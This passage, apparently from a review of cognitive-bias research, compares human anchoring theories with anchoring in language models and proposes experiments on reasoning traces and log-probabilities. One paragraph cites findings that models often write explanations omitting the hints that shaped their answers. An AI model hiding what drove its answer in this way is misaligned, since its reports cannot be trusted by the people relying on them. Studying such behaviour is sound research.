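where x is the value that the person's knowledge points to. When people with the same x start from two different anchors, the distance between their average estimates is rᵗ times the distance between the anchors. So in this model the anchoring index is simply rᵗ. With r = 0.8, x = 300 miles and anchors of 100 and 500, four steps give average estimates of about 218 and 382, an index of 0.41.

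Each step also takes time. Suppose the time for one step is as bad for the person as 10 miles of error, and count only the average bias, ignoring random variation. The seventh step reduces the bias from 52 to 42 miles, which is just enough to justify the time. The eighth would remove only 8 miles, so the person should stop at seven, with an index of 0.21. If the time for a step is as bad as 20 miles of error, they should stop after four, with an index of 0.41. The model therefore predicts stronger anchoring when time matters more and weaker anchoring when accuracy matters more. The general-knowledge result of Röseler and colleagues also counts against the model, unless people normally stop within about four seconds.

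Lieder and colleagues assume that people settle on a number of adjustment steps suited to the situation, rather than stopping at the first plausible value. The two rules predict different results for extreme anchors. If people stop at the first plausible value, moving the anchor further outside the plausible range adds steps but doesn't change the final estimate. If the number of steps is fixed, the remaining bias grows in proportion to the anchor's distance. According to Lieder and colleagues, people's bias grows with distance at first, then more slowly once anchors become unrealistic, which matches neither rule exactly. An experimenter can test a language model the same way with a series of increasingly distant anchors, whether or not the model writes a trace.

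The argument about effort is harder to apply to language models. It requires a penalty for each step, such as one for long traces during training. If a model's training included no such penalty, saving steps would not justify stopping early.

### What could stand in for time

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so giving it more time has no effect by itself. An experimenter has to vary how many tokens come before the answer.

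When a model answers without a reasoning trace, its output contains no sequence of candidate values to observe. Repeated samples don't provide one, because they are separate answers, not steps toward a single one. Some form of adjustment could take place across the network's successive layers as it processes each token, but only measurements inside the network could reveal it.

The adjustment theory makes predictions that an experimenter can check against a model's reasoning trace. The first candidate value should be the anchor or close to it. Later candidates should move away from it in one direction, or mostly in one direction if the model can backtrack. The final answer should lie near the edge of the plausible range that is closest to the anchor, and answers should be less biased when the trace has more steps.

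The simplest manipulation is to vary the reasoning budget, a limit on how many tokens the model may write before answering. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) requested budgets of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and recorded how many tokens the models actually used. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 437, 575 and 620 tokens at the three nonzero budgets. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at each of them, because the service that passed on the requests converted every limit to an effort level. DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 reasoning model did not follow the limits and wrote more than 1,000 tokens on average even with a budget of 0. A researcher who recorded only the requested budgets could have mistaken GPT-5.1's unchanged token use for evidence that an eightfold increase in reasoning made no difference.

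An experimenter can get better control by stopping a trace after 50, 100 or 200 tokens and adding a line prompting the model for its final answer. If the adjustment happens during the trace, these early answers should start near the anchor and move steadily towards the final answer. If they match the final answer from the start, the trace did not produce the movement. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Kraishan ran this test.

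Another possibility is to have the model revise its estimate, following the experiment by Simmons and colleagues. The model answers the comparative and absolute questions, is reminded of the anchor and both of its answers, and can then revise the estimate. Half of the anchors are plausible and half are absurd. If models adjust as people do, revisions should move away from the absurd anchors and show no such tendency for the plausible ones. The experimenter can also tell the model the correct direction by changing one sentence. A prize has no obvious equivalent, because promising $100 in a prompt may change the style of an answer without changing how much work goes into it.

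### Does more reasoning reduce anchoring?

Reasoning models showed weaker anchoring in the SynAnchors tests, but they also differed from the other models in size and training, so the result cannot settle this question.

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of longer reasoning. They simulated price negotiations in which the seller used an anchor to influence the buyer. When they told the buyer about the tactic, the reasoning models o1 and QwQ lost significantly less to it than non-reasoning models did. Even without the warning, QwQ lost less than Qwen2.5, the model it was built from. But the training that turned Qwen2.5 into QwQ may have changed more than the length of its reasoning.

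Kraishan could switch reasoning on and off in the same model, at least for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Across six biases, reasoning models were no less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts, and bias did not reliably fall as the number of reasoning tokens rose. These averages are weak evidence about anchoring, because it was the only one of the six biases that clearly ran in the same direction as in humans. The evidence on anchoring alone comes from five questions with answers on a fixed scale. Anchors moved the answers by an average of 16% of the scale's length, and this effect did not reliably change with more reasoning.

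Five questions are too few to rule out a moderate reduction. The weakest anchoring in the study came from a reasoning model, Qwen3 (11% of the scale), and the strongest from Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning (20%). The range of trace lengths was also narrow. In the river example, most of the decline in bias happens over the first few steps, and nobody knows whether a step corresponds to some number of tokens or, if it does, how many.

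Huang and colleagues tried to reduce anchoring in two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, by changing the prompt. The table gives the share of questions that counted as anchored under each prompt.

| Added to the prompt | Llama, two-step | Llama, one-step | Qwen, two-step | Qwen, one-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.3% | 29.0% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Advice to think carefully | 38.3% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
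| A relevant background fact | 43.3% | 62.2% | 38.3% | 42.5% |
| A second turn to rethink the answer | 36.7% | 41.0% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Reflection on independent criteria | 19.0% | 33.3% | 34.5% | 50.0% |

With 60 two-step questions, a change of 1.7 points is a single question, so most of the small differences are not meaningful. A second turn to rethink the answer is the closest of these to an extra round of adjustment, and it did not help. Llama's two-step result fell by one question, while Qwen's rose from 43.3% to 55.0%. This contradicts the simple prediction that more steps leave less bias, but it doesn't refute the version of the theory that Simmons and colleagues defend, since a model that is unsure which way to adjust may revise towards the anchor.

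Only the last prompt clearly reduced anchoring on two-step questions. It asked the model how it would judge the quantity without a reference value, and allowed up to 128 tokens for an answer before the final estimate. Because the prompt also directs the model away from the anchor, the benefit could come from that instruction instead of the added reasoning. On one-step questions, the share of anchored answers went up in both models. Part of that rise may be random variation, because extra text can make a model's answers vary more and the relative error counts that variation as anchoring.

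The background facts test another part of the theory. A relevant fact should narrow the plausible range and so reduce the index, but the facts reduced anchoring only for Qwen on two-step questions. Many such facts contain numbers. To help with a question about plastic waste, for example, Huang and colleagues told the model that the UK has about 27.8 million households, a number that could act as a second anchor.

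### Reading the traces

Huang and colleagues also counted how often DeepSeek-R1's traces explicitly mentioned information related to the anchor, using another language model as the judge. These mentions were more frequent for questions that counted as anchored than for other questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that other information in the trace had gradually diluted the anchor where the effect was weak.

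Adjustment does not clearly predict this pattern. If every estimate starts at the anchor, the anchor could appear in every trace, with more steps after it in the less anchored ones. A count of mentions does not record where the candidate values started or which way they moved. The pattern could also arise because DeepSeek-R1 can answer some questions without discussing or following the anchor. On questions it can't answer, it may do both, without the discussion causing the shift.

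Kraishan's experiment offers a rough check, because one condition told the models to restate every number in the prompt, including the anchor, before answering. This instruction lowered anchoring slightly on all five questions, by 1.5% of the scale on average, though the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The result does not support the idea that mentioning an anchor strengthens its effect.

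More generally, traces can also omit what influenced an answer. Kraishan cites work by Turpin and colleagues in which models wrote plausible explanations that left out cues their answers had depended on. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models mention the hints that influenced them less than half the time. So an answer may be anchored even if the anchor never appears in the trace.

The opposite error is also possible. Human writing contains many examples of people reasoning "that's too low, so perhaps a bit more", and a model trained on it could produce such a passage after the anchor has already determined the answer. Research on people has a similar weakness. Röseler and colleagues note that participants have reported stepwise adjustments in one direction, but in one of the studies the researchers had instructed them to adjust that way.

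### Why a weaker effect is not enough

Most of the other accounts also predict that anchoring falls with longer reasoning, so even a clear fall would not establish adjustment. Under selective accessibility, a longer trace gives the model more chances to bring up facts that contradict the anchor. If the model copies numbers from nearby text, a longer trace puts more text and numbers between the anchor and the answer. A longer trace might also help the model recall the correct answer, after which the anchor no longer matters.

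A sensible weighing of evidence gives the same curve without any value starting at the anchor and moving away from it. Suppose a model treats the anchor as one piece of evidence and gives it the same weight as each estimate it derives from its own knowledge. With one such estimate, the anchor gets half the weight and the index is 0.50. With four, it gets a fifth and the index is 0.20.

Editing a trace could separate these accounts better than lengthening it. In the adjustment loop, the next value depends on the current value and on what the model finds plausible, but not on where the process began. Suppose the anchor for a river's length is 100 miles, the plausible range is 250 to 350, and the trace has reached 200. The experimenter changes the 200 to 400 and lets the model continue. A model that adjusts should come down and stop near 350, as if it had started from a high anchor. If the anchor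 instead led the model to write reasons for thinking the river is short, those reasons remain in the trace, and the answer should stay low.

A high answer would need a further check, because the model might be copying the new number. The experimenter could put 400 in the same place but describe it as the length of a different river. If the answer rises just as much, the model is responding to the number's presence rather than using it as the current estimate.

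## Selective accessibility

According to the selective accessibility theory, an anchor affects people's estimates only because it starts a search for facts that fit it. A low anchor for the length of a river, for example, would bring to mind mostly reasons for thinking the river is short. A model's reasoning trace may be one-sided in the same way. Researchers can read, delete and replace the facts a model writes down, whereas they can't observe the facts a person has in mind. The evidence for the theory in people is weaker than its long influence suggests, because more recent tests of its central step have failed.

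### How a comparison could bias an estimate

Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, describe a process with three steps:

1. People treat the comparative question as a hypothesis. Asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, they test whether it could be 3,000 miles long.
2. They search their memory for facts that fit. They may think of the river running all the way from the northern to the southern border of the United States.
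3. When they answer the absolute question, these facts are still easy to recall, so the estimate draws on them.

With an anchor of 200 miles, people may think only of the Mississippi's course through Louisiana, and their estimate will be lower than with an anchor of 3,000 miles. Looking for facts that fit is a sensible way to test whether the river is 3,000 miles long, but people's estimates are skewed when they reuse those facts for a later question that doesn't mention 3,000 miles.

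The theory mainly concerns plausible anchors. Someone asked whether a river is longer or shorter than 25,000 miles only needs to know that no river is that long, and has no reason to search for facts that fit that length.

Numeric priming involves no facts. If mere exposure to 3,000 makes it a likely answer, it should do so whether the number referred to the river's length, its width or the price of a boat. *Anchoring effect*, which Strack and Mussweiler wrote with Birte Englich, also points out that anchoring can last for a week, although people come across many other numbers in that time.

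Psychologists also disagree about which facts people look for. Grau and Bohner (2014), in *Anchoring Revisited*, ran two studies with 184 people and concluded that people retrieve knowledge that fits their own answer to the comparative question rather than the anchor. Someone who says the Mississippi is shorter than 3,000 miles would then think of reasons it is short.

### Changing what the second question asks

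To separate the effect of facts from that of bare numbers, Strack and Mussweiler asked 32 students to compare one dimension of a building with a high or low anchor. Half of the students then answered an absolute question about the same dimension, and the other half answered one about a different dimension, such as the width of the Brandenburg Gate after comparing its height with the anchor. The table gives the average estimates in metres.

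| Building | Anchors | Same dimension: after low, after high | Different dimension: after low, after high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandenburg Gate | 25 and 150 | 30.0, 82.5 | 32.3, 45.0 |
| Cologne Cathedral | 60 and 320 | 88.8, 272.5 | 101.3, 105.5 |

The anchoring index calculated from these means falls from 0.42 to 0.10 for the gate and from 0.71 to 0.02 for the cathedral. Numeric priming alone should have affected both dimensions equally, so the result counts against it as a full explanation. But each figure comes from only about four people, and selective accessibility is not the only theory that fits. A student who took 150 metres as a hint about the gate's height would have had less reason to use it for the width. The instructions described the anchors as random to discourage such reasoning, but may not have prevented it.

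A change of dimension doesn't always remove the effect. *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring* (Harris and Speekenbrink, 2016) found that an anchor for weight could shift estimates of height only if people had answered a comparative question. Selective accessibility can explain this too, since facts that suggest something is heavy often suggest that it is tall.

In a second experiment, also with 32 students, Strack and Mussweiler changed the object instead. Some students compared the winter temperature in the Antarctic with −20°C or −50°C and then estimated the winter temperature in Hawaii. Their average estimates were 22.3°C after the higher anchor and 23.3°C after the lower one, a small shift away from the anchor. Estimates of Kant's year of birth showed the same pattern after a comparison about Aristotle's. Strack and Mussweiler argue that people use the Antarctic as a contrast because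 facts about it don't apply to Hawaii.

The selective accessibility theory can explain a shift towards the anchor, a shift away from it, or no shift, depending on whether the retrieved facts apply to the second question. It makes a firm prediction only if the researcher decides in advance which facts apply.

### Looking for the facts themselves

Mussweiler and Strack later tried to detect the retrieved facts. As *Anchoring effect* describes, participants judged whether the average German car cost more or less than either 40,000 or 20,000 marks. They then had to decide as quickly as possible whether strings of letters were words. They recognised words linked to expensive cars, such as "Mercedes" and "BMW", faster after the high anchor, and words linked to cheaper cars, such as "VW", faster after the low anchor.

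Chapman and Johnson describe a similar experiment with temperatures in Germany, in which a high anchor sped up recognition of "hot" and "sun", and a low anchor sped up recognition of "cold" and "snow". They also describe a more direct test, in which people compared the length of the river Elbe with an anchor and then listed the features of the river that came to mind. People given the high anchor tended to list features that implied a long river, while those given the low anchor tended to list features that implied a short one.

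Response times offer indirect support. In Strack and Mussweiler's third experiment, 67 students took about a third less time to answer the absolute question after a plausible anchor than after an absurd one, perhaps because they had already recalled relevant facts. Students who spent longer on a plausible comparison also tended to answer the absolute question faster, but the correlation was weak (−0.21).

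In the same experiment, absurd anchors moved estimates at least as much as plausible ones. This is awkward for selective accessibility because absurd anchors should require little retrieval. Students asked whether Gandhi lived to 140 estimated his age at death at 67 on average, compared with 50 for those asked about nine. Strack and Mussweiler suggest that people replace an absurd anchor with the nearest plausible value and then test that value, which adds a step that looks much like adjustment.

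### Arguing against the anchor

If anchoring comes from a one-sided set of facts, adding facts from the other side should reduce it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested this on 60 German car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter arrived in a ten-year-old Opel Kadett and asked whether a dent was worth repairing. He told some of the experts he thought the car should sell for 2,800 marks, and told the rest 5,000. Each expert said whether that figure was too high or too low and then estimated the car's value. Half of them also had to give reasons against the experimenter's figure before estimating.

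Without this extra question, the average estimates were 2,520 marks after the low anchor and 3,563 after the high one, an index of 0.47. With it, they were 2,783 and 3,130, an index of 0.16. The experimenter introduced the question by saying that a friend also found the figure too high, or too low. The friend's opinion could have moved the estimates even if the experts had retrieved no new facts.

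A second experiment makes the result harder to interpret. Mussweiler and colleagues asked 31 students whether Chancellor Kohl's chance of winning the next election was higher or lower than an anchor of 20% or 80%, and asked a similar question about the opposition leader's nomination. Some students then listed three arguments in favour of the outcome, some listed three against, and the rest listed none. The arguments moved estimates in the direction they supported after either anchor, but the gap between estimates after the high and low anchors didn't reliably change. Each group had only about ten students, so the experiment could have missed a moderate change.

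If the effect of arguments is simply added to the effect of an anchor, they provide little evidence about what causes the anchor's effect. The experts' counterarguments lowered the high group's estimates and raised the low group's, which would narrow the gap whatever had caused it.

Chapman and Johnson derive a more specific prediction. If an anchor already makes people think of facts that agree with it, asking them for such facts should change nothing, while asking for conflicting facts should reduce the effect. They found this pattern in their experiments. But among Mussweiler and colleagues' students, those who saw the high anchor and then listed supporting arguments gave estimates half a standard deviation higher than those who saw it and listed none. Chapman and Johnson would not predict this result, though the experiment was too small to overturn their finding.

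### An anchor that should do nothing

Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, tested a less obvious prediction. People who consider whether the average annual temperature in New York is above or below 102°F will think of hot days. If they are then asked to estimate the summer temperature, the anchor should have no extra effect, because that question would make them think of hot days anyway. An anchor of −4°F should lower their estimate, because it makes them think of cold days, which a question about summer would not. If they are asked about winter instead, the −4°F anchor should have no extra effect and the 102°F anchor should raise their estimate.

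The estimates followed this pattern in an online experiment with 614 people. The averages below are in °F and exclude the highest and lowest 20% of answers in each group.

| Comparison made first | Summer estimate | Winter estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 29.5 |
| Annual temperature with 102°F | 81.5 | 35.1 |
| Annual temperature with −4°F | 78.4 | 30.4 |

Only the estimates of 78.4 and 35.1 differ reliably from those made without a comparison. An experiment about cars gave a similar result. Comparing the price of an average new car with $100,000 raised estimates for a small city car from about $17,200 to $21,400, but comparing it with $1,000 did not lower them.

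Rival theories do not easily explain this asymmetry. Adjustment and numeric priming both predict shifts in both directions. If people treated the anchor as a hint, they should find 102°F more useful than −4°F for judging summer, but the opposite happened.

The main weakness is that the anchor that had no effect was always the one closer to the unanchored estimate. In the summer question, the −4°F anchor was about 87 degrees from that estimate and moved it by about 4 degrees, or 5% of the distance. The 102°F anchor was only 19 degrees away, so a 5% shift would be only about 1 degree, which would be hard to detect. Bahník and Strack tried to correct for distance statistically. The difference between the two anchors remained significant for cars (p = 0.04), was borderline for summer temperatures (p = 0.06) and disappeared for winter temperatures (p = 0.61).

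A third experiment, with 615 people, partly addresses this objection. Comparing New York's *summer* temperature with 102°F raised the summer estimate from 82.2 to 85.5, while comparing its *annual* temperature with 102°F left the summer estimate at 82.4, so the anchor was far enough away to have an effect. But the summer comparison also matches the second question more closely, and several theories predict a larger effect when the two questions match.

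### Two failures at the central step

The theory depends on its second step, in which a comparison makes fitting facts easier to recall than conflicting ones. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) ran four experiments using an existing test that they considered a signature of this process, and a fifth using another method. None produced evidence of selective accessibility. FORRT, an open-research organisation, lists this work in its atlas of replications as a failed replication of *The use of category and exemplar knowledge*, the paper that reported the German car experiment.

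These failures remove much of the most direct support for the second step, but they don't show that anchors never affect what people recall. Harris and colleagues also argue that some earlier tests of the theory had a shaky theoretical basis. If so, negative results on those tests are also weaker evidence against it. The failures don't cast doubt on anchoring itself, which they found remarkably robust.

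Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, examined the retrieved information more directly. People compared a category's value with an anchor, named an example from the category, and then estimated the category's value. Under selective accessibility, people who had compared the price of an average car with a high figure, for example, should tend to name expensive cars. The examples were not biased towards the anchor, although people who gave examples with higher values also gave higher estimates.

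So the study contradicts the second step, at least for examples. It is consistent with the third step, in which people base their estimates on whatever comes to mind, but doesn't establish it, because someone who already believes that cars are expensive may both name an expensive car and give a high estimate. One example also shows only part of what a person recalls, since someone might name the most familiar car while thinking about several luxury ones.

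In a separate experiment that year, Bahník's *Anchoring without scale distortion* had people compare each of thirteen objects with its own random anchor, all on the same scale. Each anchor still influenced the estimate for its object, despite the other comparisons. People must therefore retain something specific to each object, as selective accessibility requires, but it could be the anchor number itself rather than facts about the object.

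Some psychologists now consider the theory falsified, while Yu and colleagues still describe it as dominant. The human results therefore offer no settled pattern against which to compare language models. A model that produces facts leaning towards the anchor would fit the theory but differ from the people in Bahník's experiment.

### Running the tests on a model

Most models can correctly state the height of the Brandenburg Gate, so a test that gives an anchor for one dimension and asks about another needs obscure buildings. If a width anchor shifts height estimates as much as a height anchor does, the model is probably responding to the number regardless of what it measures. A smaller shift from the width anchor would fit selective accessibility, but it would also fit a model that uses the anchor as a hint.

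Changing the units as well as the dimension makes the test more informative. Suppose a model judges whether a statue weighs more or less than either 90 tonnes or 900 kilograms, then estimates its height in metres. If the model copies or is primed by the digits, the estimate should be higher after 900 kilograms. If it retrieves facts about large or small statues, the estimate should be higher after 90 tonnes. The prompt should attribute the figure to a random-number generator, because a model that treated it as evidence would also give a higher estimate after 90 tonnes.

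An experimenter can also remove the number from the prompt, which leaves the model no figure to copy. *Variations on anchoring* points out that selective accessibility still predicts an effect if people compare the target with an object instead of a number. A model could judge whether a tapir is heavier or lighter than a dog, or than a horse, and then estimate the tapir's weight in kilograms.

Models suit Bahník and Strack's test better than people do because a model can answer the same question after dozens of different anchors. The experimenter could plot the shift in its answer against the anchor's distance on each side. If the two curves still differ where the distances are equal, distance can't explain the asymmetry.

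The word-recognition test has a close counterpart in log-probabilities. After the comparison about German cars, the experimenter adds the words "One German car maker is" and reads the probability of each possible next word. A simple score is

fit = [ln P(Mercedes after high) − ln P(Mercedes after low)] − [ln P(VW after high) − ln P(VW after low)]

Suppose that, compared with the low anchor, the high anchor doubles the probability of "Mercedes" from 0.15 to 0.30 and halves that of "VW" from 0.40 to 0.20. The score is then ln 2 + ln 2, or about 1.39. A score of 0 would mean that the ratio of the two probabilities was the same under both anchors.

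Any mention of 40,000 marks might make the word "Mercedes" more likely and so raise the score, because large sums of money often appear near that word in text. The experimenter therefore needs to measure the same score after a comparison about something else, such as the price of a kitchen. If that score is 1.20, only 0.19 of the original 1.39 is specific to comparing the price of cars. *Anchoring effect* reports a similar control in people. After participants compared their own general knowledge with a high anchor, they could more easily recall evidence that they were knowledgeable, but not evidence about someone close to them.

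The probabilities can also show whether the anchor affects the comparison itself. Jacowitz and Kahneman set the high anchor so that 15% of their calibration group gave estimates above it. Chapman and Johnson note that a much larger share of the people who saw the anchor judged the quantity to be above it, so the anchor had influenced them before they gave any estimate. An experimenter can compare the probability of "Higher" with the share of a model's unanchored estimates that exceed the anchor. The experimenter should also vary the order of "higher" and "lower", in case the model is more likely to choose whichever comes first.

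To repeat Bahník's example test, the experimenter makes the comparison, then asks the model to name a car and looks up the car's price. If high anchors raise the model's estimates but don't lead it to name more expensive cars, the model shows the same pattern as the human participants. The experimenter can then do something that isn't possible with people, which is to replace the named car with a cheaper one before asking for the estimate. If the estimate falls, the example affected it, and the example and estimate weren't merely results of the same belief.

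### One question in full

A list of facts gives more information than one example. The number of street lamps in Lisbon makes a suitable question, because a model is unlikely to have memorised it but can reason about it. The test has four steps:

1. Ask "How many street lamps are there in Lisbon? Reply with a number only" in 200 separate conversations. Use the 15th and 85th percentiles of the answers as anchors. Suppose they are 40,000 and 120,000.
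2. In new conversations, say that a random-number generator produced one of these numbers, and ask whether Lisbon has more or fewer street lamps than that.
3. Ask "List five facts about Lisbon that help to judge how many street lamps it has. Do not use any numbers."
4. Ask the question from the first step again.

A second model reads the lists without seeing the anchors and labels each fact as suggesting many lamps, few lamps or neither. For example, Lisbon's dense, narrow streets might suggest many lamps, and its small area might suggest few. The experimenter deletes any line that describes the total directly, such as "Lisbon has a huge number of lamps", because it would only repeat the anchor in words.

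The experimenter then repeats the last step with different text before it. The table compares what selective accessibility predicts with what would happen if the model took the number straight from the comparative question. The comparison assumes that the facts affect the estimate only through the written list.

| Text before the final question | Selective accessibility | Direct use of the number |
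|---|---|---|
| Comparison and the model's own facts | Shift towards the anchor | Shift towards the anchor |
| The same facts, with the anchor and comparison deleted | Most of the shift remains | No shift |
| Comparison, with facts written after the other anchor | Shift shrinks or reverses | Shift remains |
| Comparison, with one balanced list for both anchors | Shift shrinks | Shift remains |
| Random number without a comparison, then facts | Little or no shift | Depends on whether the model uses unrelated numbers |

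Suppose the median estimates in the first row are 60,000 and 92,000, which gives an index of 0.40. If the facts alone produce medians of 64,000 and 88,000, the index is 0.30, so the lists can reproduce three quarters of the shift. If the facts alone produce no shift, and swapping the lists makes no difference, the lists don't explain the anchoring effect, even if they are one-sided.

The clearest result against the theory would be estimates that differ greatly between the two anchors while the lists are equally balanced after both. A single question could produce this by chance, so the experimenter would need to ask dozens of questions and predict in advance how much the lists should differ.

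Deleting the list while keeping the comparison is a useful check, but it can't refute the theory, because the model may retrieve facts without writing them down, and only measurements inside the network could reveal them. Asking for a list could also make the model retrieve facts before answering when it would otherwise have retrieved none. The log-probability test requires no list, so it should be run alongside this one.

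### How far the analogy goes

Huang and colleagues suggest that selective accessibility may offer a "partial analogy" for anchoring in language models, but they do not claim that people and models share the same process. Later they go somewhat further and describe a "shallow form of selective accessibility" in which words such as "higher" and "lower" shape the output. They base this partly on measurements inside one small model and partly on the benefit of asking a model to set its own criteria before answering.

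Huang and colleagues' results support part of the analogy, because comparison seemed to matter for the larger models. The own-criteria prompt also resembles Chapman and Johnson's method of directing people's attention to facts that conflict with the anchor. However, Huang and colleagues did not test whether high anchors made facts suggesting high values more likely, or whether the estimates depended on such facts. By calling the two tests "semantic priming" and "numerical priming", they also assumed which mechanism each test measures, and the name alone doesn't make a two-step question evidence of semantic priming.

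The word "shallow" points to another mismatch. *Anchoring effect* distinguishes a relatively shallow influence on which number people choose as a standard from a deeper one, in which they compare that number with the target and retrieve facts that fit. Selective accessibility is the deeper one. If the comparison's words affect a model's answer without the model retrieving facts about the target, the process is closer to what the chapter calls shallow.

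It's also not enough to show that an anchor changes which facts a model retrieves, because everything a language model writes depends on the text before it. If a prompt mentions giraffes' legs, the model is more likely to write about legs, and if it mentions a large sum of money, words for expensive things become more likely. Selective accessibility is the narrower claim that comparing the target with the anchor makes facts about the target that fit the anchor easier to retrieve, and that those facts then move the estimate. A model could meet the first condition without the second, for example by listing one-sided facts about Lisbon but taking its estimate directly from the 120,000 in the prompt.

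Huang and colleagues' slot-machine test falls outside the original theory because it includes no question comparing the pelican's weight with 114. Strack and Mussweiler mention similar experiments on people, including the one in which participants copied out pages of numbers, and say these experiments may involve different mechanisms. The theory does cover a number from a wheel of fortune if a comparative question follows, because it requires a comparison but doesn't restrict where the number comes from.

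*Anchoring effect* later extended the theory to unrelated numbers. People who know little about a quantity may compare it, unprompted, with any number that comes to mind. A model could do this too, for example by writing in its trace that 114 kilograms seems too heavy for a pelican. But unless the researcher finds some sign of such a comparison, the extension could explain any shift.

The effect of incidental numbers is doubtful even in people. FORRT's entry on *Incidental environmental anchors* lists two failed replications of an experiment in which a number in the surroundings seemed to affect sales estimates. The larger replication, Many Labs 2, found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which was not distinguishable from zero, compared with 0.30 in the original study. A model whose estimates reliably follow a number from a slot machine may therefore be doing something most people don't.

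## Scale distortion

Selective accessibility implies that different anchors lead people to different beliefs about the object. Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon, who proposed the theory of scale distortion in 2012, argued that anchors often change only the number people give, even in objective units such as pounds, metres and calories.

To tell the two theories apart, an experimenter has to ask about the same weight in another way. This is easy with a language model, but its answers are harder to interpret than a person's.

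### The same giraffe, a different number

An estimate can be treated as a translation, T, from an impression of weight, w, into a number of pounds. The theories differ in which part the anchor changes:

no anchor: estimate = T(w)

changed response (scale distortion): estimate = Tₐ(w)

changed belief: estimate = T(wₐ)

Suppose a giraffe feels like a 6 on someone's private scale of heaviness from 0 to 10. Normally 1,000 pounds also feels like a 6, so they estimate that the giraffe weighs 1,000 pounds. If they have just estimated that a wolf weighs 100 pounds, 1,000 pounds feels heavier by contrast, like a 7, and 700 pounds feels like a 6. They then answer 700, even though the giraffe still feels like a 6 to them.

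Thinking about the wolf might instead have made them picture a smaller giraffe, one that feels like a 5. If 700 pounds normally feels like a 5, they would also answer 700. But when asked to name another animal that weighs as much as a giraffe, someone whose scale has changed still names an animal that feels like a 6, while someone whose belief has changed names a lighter one.

Much of Frederick and Mochon's evidence comes from sequential anchoring, in which people estimate a value for one object and then for another. In this example, nobody is asked whether a giraffe weighs more than 100 pounds before estimating its weight. The method suits their theory because facts about wolves are of little use in judging a giraffe, so selective accessibility gives no obvious reason to expect the first estimate to affect the second.

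### Changing the unit

In one of Frederick and Mochon's experiments, people who had first estimated a blue whale's weight in pounds gave higher estimates of a giraffe's weight in pounds than people who estimated only the giraffe's weight. Estimating the whale's weight in tons had no such effect. If thinking about a whale had made giraffes seem heavier, the unit used for the whale should not have mattered.

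Harris and Speekenbrink repeated this experiment with an elephant in place of the whale and analysed the answers of 835 people. They also asked some participants whether a giraffe weighs more or less than an elephant.

| Before estimating the giraffe | Average estimate (pounds) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,131 |
| Elephant's weight in pounds | 1,488 |
| Elephant's weight in tons | 1,065 |
| Elephant's weight in pounds, then the comparison | 1,593 |
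| Elephant's weight in tons, then the comparison | 1,588 |

The results without the comparison match Frederick and Mochon's, but the unit made no difference when people made the comparison. A defender of scale distortion can reply that the comparison led people to convert tons into pounds, and the converted number then distorted the pound scale.

That reply works less well for height, because there is no fixed conversion from pounds to feet. In another of Harris and Speekenbrink's experiments, people who first estimated a wolf's weight and compared it with a giraffe's gave an average estimate of 16.5 feet for the giraffe's height. People who estimated only the height averaged 19.8 feet. The result was less clear when a random-number generator supplied the weight. Height estimates averaged 15.3 feet after a low weight and 15.7 feet after a high one, a difference that could easily be chance,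 and both averages were below the 17.1 feet that people gave without an anchor.

A change of unit may also weaken anchoring without removing it. Harris and Speekenbrink showed people a credit card bill for $1,937 and asked how much they would repay. Among those who did not repay everything, the median repayment was $200 when the bill listed no minimum payment, $94 when it listed a minimum of $38.74, and $150 when it expressed that same minimum as 2% of the balance.

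In *Anchoring in sequential judgments*, Mochon and Frederick (2013) tested whether an anchor has to be a number. Participants judged whether a camera costs more or less than $6, $900, a pack of batteries or a washing machine, and then estimated its price. The average estimate was $164 after the $6 anchor and $376 after the $900 anchor. After the batteries and the washing machine, which cost about $6 and $900, the averages were $158 and $189, which did not differ significantly. If comparing a camera with something expensive brings to mind reasons why cameras are expensive, the washing machine should have raised the estimates too.

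That experiment was fairly small and used a single product, but *Variations on anchoring* found the same thing with 388 people and 21 scales, such as kilograms and kilometres per hour. Asking whether a donkey weighs more or less than a fox, or than an elephant, did not reliably change estimates of the donkey's weight. Having people first estimate the weight of the fox or the elephant in kilograms did change them. Estimates after the low and high anchors then differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

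If only the number and its unit matter, it should also make little difference which object people compare with the anchor. Mochon and Frederick found that a price anchor moved estimates of a camera's price about as much when people had first compared the anchor with the price of a GPS device as when they had compared it with the camera's price. They also found that an anchor for one dimension of an object can shift estimates of another dimension when both use the same unit. This second finding conflicts with the result of Strack and Mussweiler's much smaller experiment on the height and width of the Brandenburg Gate.

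According to Bahník, estimating a raccoon's weight affects a later estimate of a giraffe's, but estimating a tricycle's weight does not. Mochon and Frederick found that anchoring does occur between dissimilar objects if people compare the two. If a pound feels heavier, it should feel heavier for tricycles as well as animals, so scale distortion theory needs a further rule about which objects share a scale.

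### Does the distortion last?

In Frederick and Mochon's theory, the distortion is momentary, so the next number on the same scale should replace it. Bahník tested this with thirteen objects. A simulated slot machine gave each of 512 people a separate anchor between 1 and 1,000 metres for each object. They made all thirteen comparisons before giving any estimates, so twelve other questions in metres came between an object's anchor and its estimate. Moving an object's own anchor from the bottom of the range to the top still raised the estimate by about 234 metres. The same change in the previous object's anchor raised it by 18 metres, which was not distinguishable from zero.

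Bahník considers two ways to defend the theory. First, people might have formed an estimate during the comparison, while the scale was distorted, and remembered it. This doesn't fit Mochon and Frederick's result, because someone comparing a price with that of a GPS device can't already be estimating the price of a camera. Second, people might have recalled the anchor when they made the estimate, which distorted the scale again. The experiment can't exclude this.

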